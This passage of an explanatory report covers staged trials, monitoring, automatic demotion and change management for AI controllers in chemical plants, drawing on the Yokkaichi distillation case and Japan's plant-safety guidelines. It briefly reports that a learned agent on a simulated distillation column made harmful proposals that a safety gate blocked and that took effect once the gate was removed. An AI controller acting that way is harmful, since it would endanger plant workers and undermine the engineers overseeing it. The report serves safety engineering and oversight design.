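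After a maintenance shutdown, the AI returned to service and ran for most of a year, through a seasonal temperature range of about 40 °C. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it used 40 percent less steam than manual control. That figure covers only the steam used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant's steam use. By 2026 the AI had been in routine use for more than four years, and ENEOS reported no problems related to the model.

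Unlike most of the systems described so far, this AI writes outputs. The difference is limited because it replaced a person who moved the valves every quarter of an hour, not a controller that corrected them every second. The case shows that a learned controller can do this kind of job for years on a real chemical process. It is weaker evidence for replacing a working PID loop on a reactor that can run away.

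### What hours without a failure prove

The Yokkaichi trial ran for 840 hours without a failure, and a simple formula gives the worst failure rate that is reasonably consistent with such a record. Assume that failures occur at random, independently of one another, at a constant rate of *r* per hour. The chance of seeing none in *n* hours is then e^(−rn). The upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

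e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

| Time without a failure | 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 840 hours | 1 in 280 hours, or one every 12 days |
| 4 years (35,040 hours) | 1 in 11,700 hours, or one every 16 months |
| 34 years (300,000 hours) | 1 in 100,000 hours, or one every 11 years |

The true rate may be far lower than the bound, but 35 days without a failure can't rule out an AI that fails about every 12 days. The plant team describes the model as 100 percent reliable, which is far more than four years can show. Safety analysts assume one failure per 100,000 hours for ordinary control. Showing that the AI matches that rate would take about 34 years without a failure, which is longer than most control systems stay in service. If the AI failed once, it would take about 54 years.

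Even these bounds are optimistic, because the assumptions behind them seldom hold. The four years at Yokkaichi include shutdowns, when the AI wasn't running. They also cover more than one version of the model. In its account of routine operation, Yokogawa reports that a new, more stable version started in April 2022. Hours from the old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

Assuming that the tests are independent is an even bigger problem. In 840 hours, the reactor's AI would write 10,080 setpoints, but most would be nearly the same decision repeated under nearly the same conditions. Using the example of a nuclear plant's protection system, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that this assumption can make reliability estimates "extremely optimistic", because software with a high failure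 rate may still be very likely to pass a long test without failing. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives one simple explanation, that all the inputs happened to be easy. Testing for longer may not help, so assessors need other evidence to rule this out. A few failures can even strengthen an assessment, presumably because they show that the test was hard enough to reveal them.

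A good record can also stop being reliable evidence when people start using a system differently. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) considers the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software faults led to massive overdoses. Eleven machines had entered use from 1982, and an assessor would have found no accidents in their record as late as 2 June 1985, the day before the first one. One fault appeared only when operators typed an unusual sequence quickly, and they needed practice to become fast enough. Something similar could happen at the reactor if operators came to trust the AI and began changing the feed more often than they had during the trial.

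A more modest approach is to ask only whether the AI is fit for its next limited period of use. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this approach for aircraft. Test flights can't show that a new type will be safe for its whole service life, but together with evidence from its design, they may support operating a small fleet for the first six months. Experience from those six months then supports the next six. The 30-day permission in the reactor's authority table works similarly.

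This argument only works if engineers have good reason, before any testing, to think the software may have no faults. They sometimes do for a short program that checks a setpoint against a heat limit, but rarely for a learned model. A plant should therefore base its safety case on the limits, the fallback and the separate trip, rather than on operating time alone, and use the trial to find errors in the AI.

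### Criteria for moving on

A plant should write down the criteria for each stage before the stage begins, because a team that has spent a year on a project will tend to judge the results good enough. The figures below are for the invented reactor, and a more hazardous process would need stricter ones.

| Stage | Start when | Finish when |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Engineers have a year of checked data that includes known upsets | The AI proposes nothing outside the authority table, and engineers can explain its large disagreements with the operators |
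| Simulator | The simulator reproduces past upsets that nobody used to build it | In every listed fault, the AI stays within limits or hands over in time |
| Test rig | The software version is fixed | The fallback and both override routes work in every test, including with the AI frozen |
| Shadow mode | Live data reaches the AI by its final route | After at least 30 days, temperature forecasts have stayed within 1 °C for the last 14 |
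| Advisory mode | Operators know how to record a rejection | The trial has included a raw material change and several feed changes, with no rejection on safety grounds in the last 30 days |
| Attended closed loop | The hazard study is complete and an extra operator is watching | For 14 days between 149 and 151 °C, there are no violations, growing swings or extra valve wear |
| Unattended closed loop | Every crew has practised taking over | The AI has run through a summer and a winter without demotion |
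| Wider limits | Engineers have studied the hazards of the new range | The AI has repeated both closed-loop stages within the new range |

*BALLAST* (2026) is one of the few proposals that give numerical criteria for such a trial. It concerns a cyber defence that keeps changing an industrial control system's configuration to hinder attackers, so a bad change could disturb the process much as a bad AI command could. At a new site, the software first observes for 14 days, and its prediction error must stay below a set threshold for seven days in a row. It then makes changes for another 14 days at half the normal frequency and with twice the normal safety margin. Any violation returns the site to a fixed configuration, and the software passes only after 5,000 changes without a violation.

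The doubled margin is worth copying because it leaves room for errors the earlier stages missed. But 14 days would be too short for a process that changes with the seasons. By the 3/n rule, 5,000 changes without a violation would show a violation rate below about 1 in 1,700, but only if the changes were independent.

*DEPLOY-RL* (2026) proposes three possible results instead of pass or fail: use the controller, defer to the fallback, or reject the controller. It concentrates tests near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable performance, where another test is most likely to change the decision, and reports needing about half as many tests this way. For the reactor, engineers might approve the AI at 8 to 9 t/h, reject it above 9.5 t/h, and keep using conventional control between 9 and 9.5 t/h until they had tested more.

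### Promotion and demotion

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for laboratories in which AI plans and runs experiments, bases increases in autonomy on demonstrated competence instead of a timetable. A system typically needs hundreds of successful operations without an incident to move from continuous human monitoring to autonomy within fixed bounds. A safety incident or broken constraint automatically demotes it, and it can advance again only after people have found the root cause and verified the correction.

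A plant needs to define carefully what counts as an operation in "hundreds of operations". In a laboratory, an operation might be a complete experiment. If each write by the reactor's AI counted as one, the AI would reach 300 in 25 hours. A better unit would be a complete event, such as a feed change, a switch of raw material or a night with a sharp fall in temperature. The AI might need several months to collect 50 of these, but engineers would learn much more about it from them.

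Automatic demotion is the stronger part of the proposal. After a near miss, there is always an argument for carrying on, because production is behind schedule or the cause seems obvious. A rule in the control system avoids that discussion. The response can still be proportionate:

- A lost connection needs no demotion, only the usual reconnection by an operator.
- If the temperature leaves the permitted range while the AI is writing, the AI returns to advisory mode until engineers have explained why.
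- After a trip that the AI may have caused, it goes back to the simulator, where engineers try to reproduce the event.

One failure doesn't always make the earlier record worthless. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that the effect depends on what assessors knew beforehand. If they specified very little, the most cautious calculation treats any failure as extremely strong evidence that the software is almost completely unreliable. With more detailed prior evidence, confidence can grow again as the software runs without further failures. This is another reason to do the hazard study and simulator work thoroughly, since the evidence they provide determines how much confidence in the AI is justified after a failure.

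### When the model or the plant changes

A trial's results apply only to the version of the AI and the version of the plant that were tested. On Rosenthal's simulated distillation column, a gate corrected the agent's harmful proposals. When the same agent ran without the gate and model predictive control (MPC), those proposals took effect. All 50 runs still finished without a failure, so a retest that checked only whether runs finished would have missed the problem.

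In the United States, plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals already need written procedures for managing such changes. The process safety standard of OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, covers changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. It exempts only "replacements in kind", according to DOE's *Management of Change* (2004), which reproduces the rule. A parallel environmental rule, reproduced by J. J. Keller (2024), lists five matters to settle before any change. The right-hand column applies them to a retrained model at the reactor.

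| What the plant must settle | For a retrained model |
|---|---|
| Technical basis | Why the old model was no longer good enough, and what data trained the new one |
| Effect on safety and health | Whether it behaves differently near the heat limit or during known faults |
| Changes to operating procedures | What operators will see, and when they should disconnect it |
| Time needed | How long the new version stays in shadow mode, and when its permission expires |
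| Authorisation | Who may approve it, and at which stage it starts |

A supplier would be wrong to describe a retrained model as a replacement in kind just because it has the same inputs, outputs and limits. Unlike identical pumps, two models trained on different data may produce different outputs in the very situations that matter. The same applies to a new version of a language model, a rewritten instruction to an agent or a wider setpoint range.

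Some changes don't require repeating the whole sequence. A new version could go through replay, the simulator and the rig in a few days, then run in shadow mode while the old version stayed in control. At Yokkaichi, the team building a new model planned to return to the current one if the new one didn't work. Keeping the old version ready to run makes that possible, as long as the plant hasn't changed in the meantime.

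### Japan's guidelines

*Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (Liaison Council of Three Ministries, 2021) gives the most detailed official method for deciding how much evidence an AI needs in a plant. It was issued in Japan by METI, the fire agency and the health and labour ministry. The required reliability level depends on how much damage a wrong output could do and how far a person can intervene between the AI's output and the equipment. The levels run from 0 through 0.1 and 0.2 to 1, and higher levels require more thorough data, design and testing.

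| Worst result of an AI error | AI only informs a person's decision | A person confirms the AI's result | The AI's result takes effect directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injury and insignificant cost | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Very minor injury, or direct damage under 10 million yen | 0.1 | 0.2 | Full safety assessment |
| Injury needing treatment, or at least 10 million yen | 0.2 | Full safety assessment | Full safety assessment |
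| Death or disabling injury, or at least 100 million yen | Full safety assessment | Full safety assessment | Full safety assessment |

If a bad setpoint at the reactor could spoil product worth 5 million yen but hurt nobody, an AI that only advises needs level 0.1. Once it writes the setpoint itself, the same model needs a full safety assessment, even though the possible error is the same. When judging the damage, engineers may take into account separate protection such as the trip, and a reliable check on the AI's output can lower levels 0.2 and 0.1 by one step. But no AI component may perform a safety function of SIL 2 or higher.

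The guidelines therefore support the view that success in advisory mode doesn't automatically qualify an AI for closed loop. They advise developers who plan to remove the human check later to consider the higher level from the start. They also require testing before operation (even for an AI that could keep learning in service), retesting after each update, and a separate assessment for every plant. Assessing each plant separately makes it hard to reach 34 years of evidence by combining the records of ten plants. The guidelines say that introducing an AI requires change management but leave the method to the plant.

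The Yokkaichi column is one of the guidelines' worked examples. The Liaison Council of Three Ministries' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) describes the AI after it had been tested on a year of plant data, with an operator making every decision. The example covers this advisory stage, not the closed loop that began ten months later. It is also not an independent test of the guidelines, because the Yokogawa manager who proposed the project and the plant's head of production engineering had both served on the committee that wrote them.

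Another AI system, developed by ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks, does write directly to a plant. It must report when conditions are outside the range it was trained on. Other plants could require this before allowing closed-loop control, and have the control system disconnect the AI whenever it gives that warning.

### The case against long trials

Waiting also has drawbacks. *DEPLOY-RL* assumes that wrongly deciding to use a controller can cause a safety violation, while deciding not to use it only means accepting the fallback's performance. That is fair for the reactor, whose PID controller holds 150 °C well, but less fair where the fallback is a person. At Yokkaichi, an adjustment every 15 minutes comes to about 17,500 in six months. If operators got one in 1,000 wrong, six more months of manual control would include about 17 mistakes. The company would also keep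 using the extra steam.

Long advisory trials can weaken the evidence. Operators tire of entering the AI's recommendations by hand, as Google's did before the company let its cooling AI act directly, and they start approving them out of habit. The plant also ages, so data from the first months of a three-year trial may no longer reflect the condition of the equipment.

Supporters of patience often cite the history of advanced process control, but it is more useful as evidence that models need maintenance after they take control. *Earning The Right To Close The Loop in Industrial AI*, an itotinsider post sponsored by an AI vendor, says the technology took almost 30 years to go from read-only calculations in the 1970s to trusted closed loop. However, Texaco's computer was already writing setpoints in 1959, and much of the delay came from slow computers, which had nothing to do with safety.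 The post also says that models drifted once they were in control, so engineers had to keep maintaining them, and no read-only trial would have removed that need.

A fixed number of months is a poor criterion, as critics of long trials argue. Once the AI's forecasts have been accurate through the usual range of feeds and raw materials, another quiet month in shadow mode adds very little, and the remaining uncertainty is about what happens when the AI acts. Engineers would learn more from an attended week in which the AI may act between 149 and 151 °C, with the trip, the fallback and an extra operator in place. The simulator and the rig are still necessary, because they are the only stages where engineers can safely cause the faults that matter most. The argument for a shorter trial is strongest for a slow process with a small permitted range. An agent that acts only during upsets can't be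 tested in a quiet attended week, because it has nothing to do until something goes wrong.
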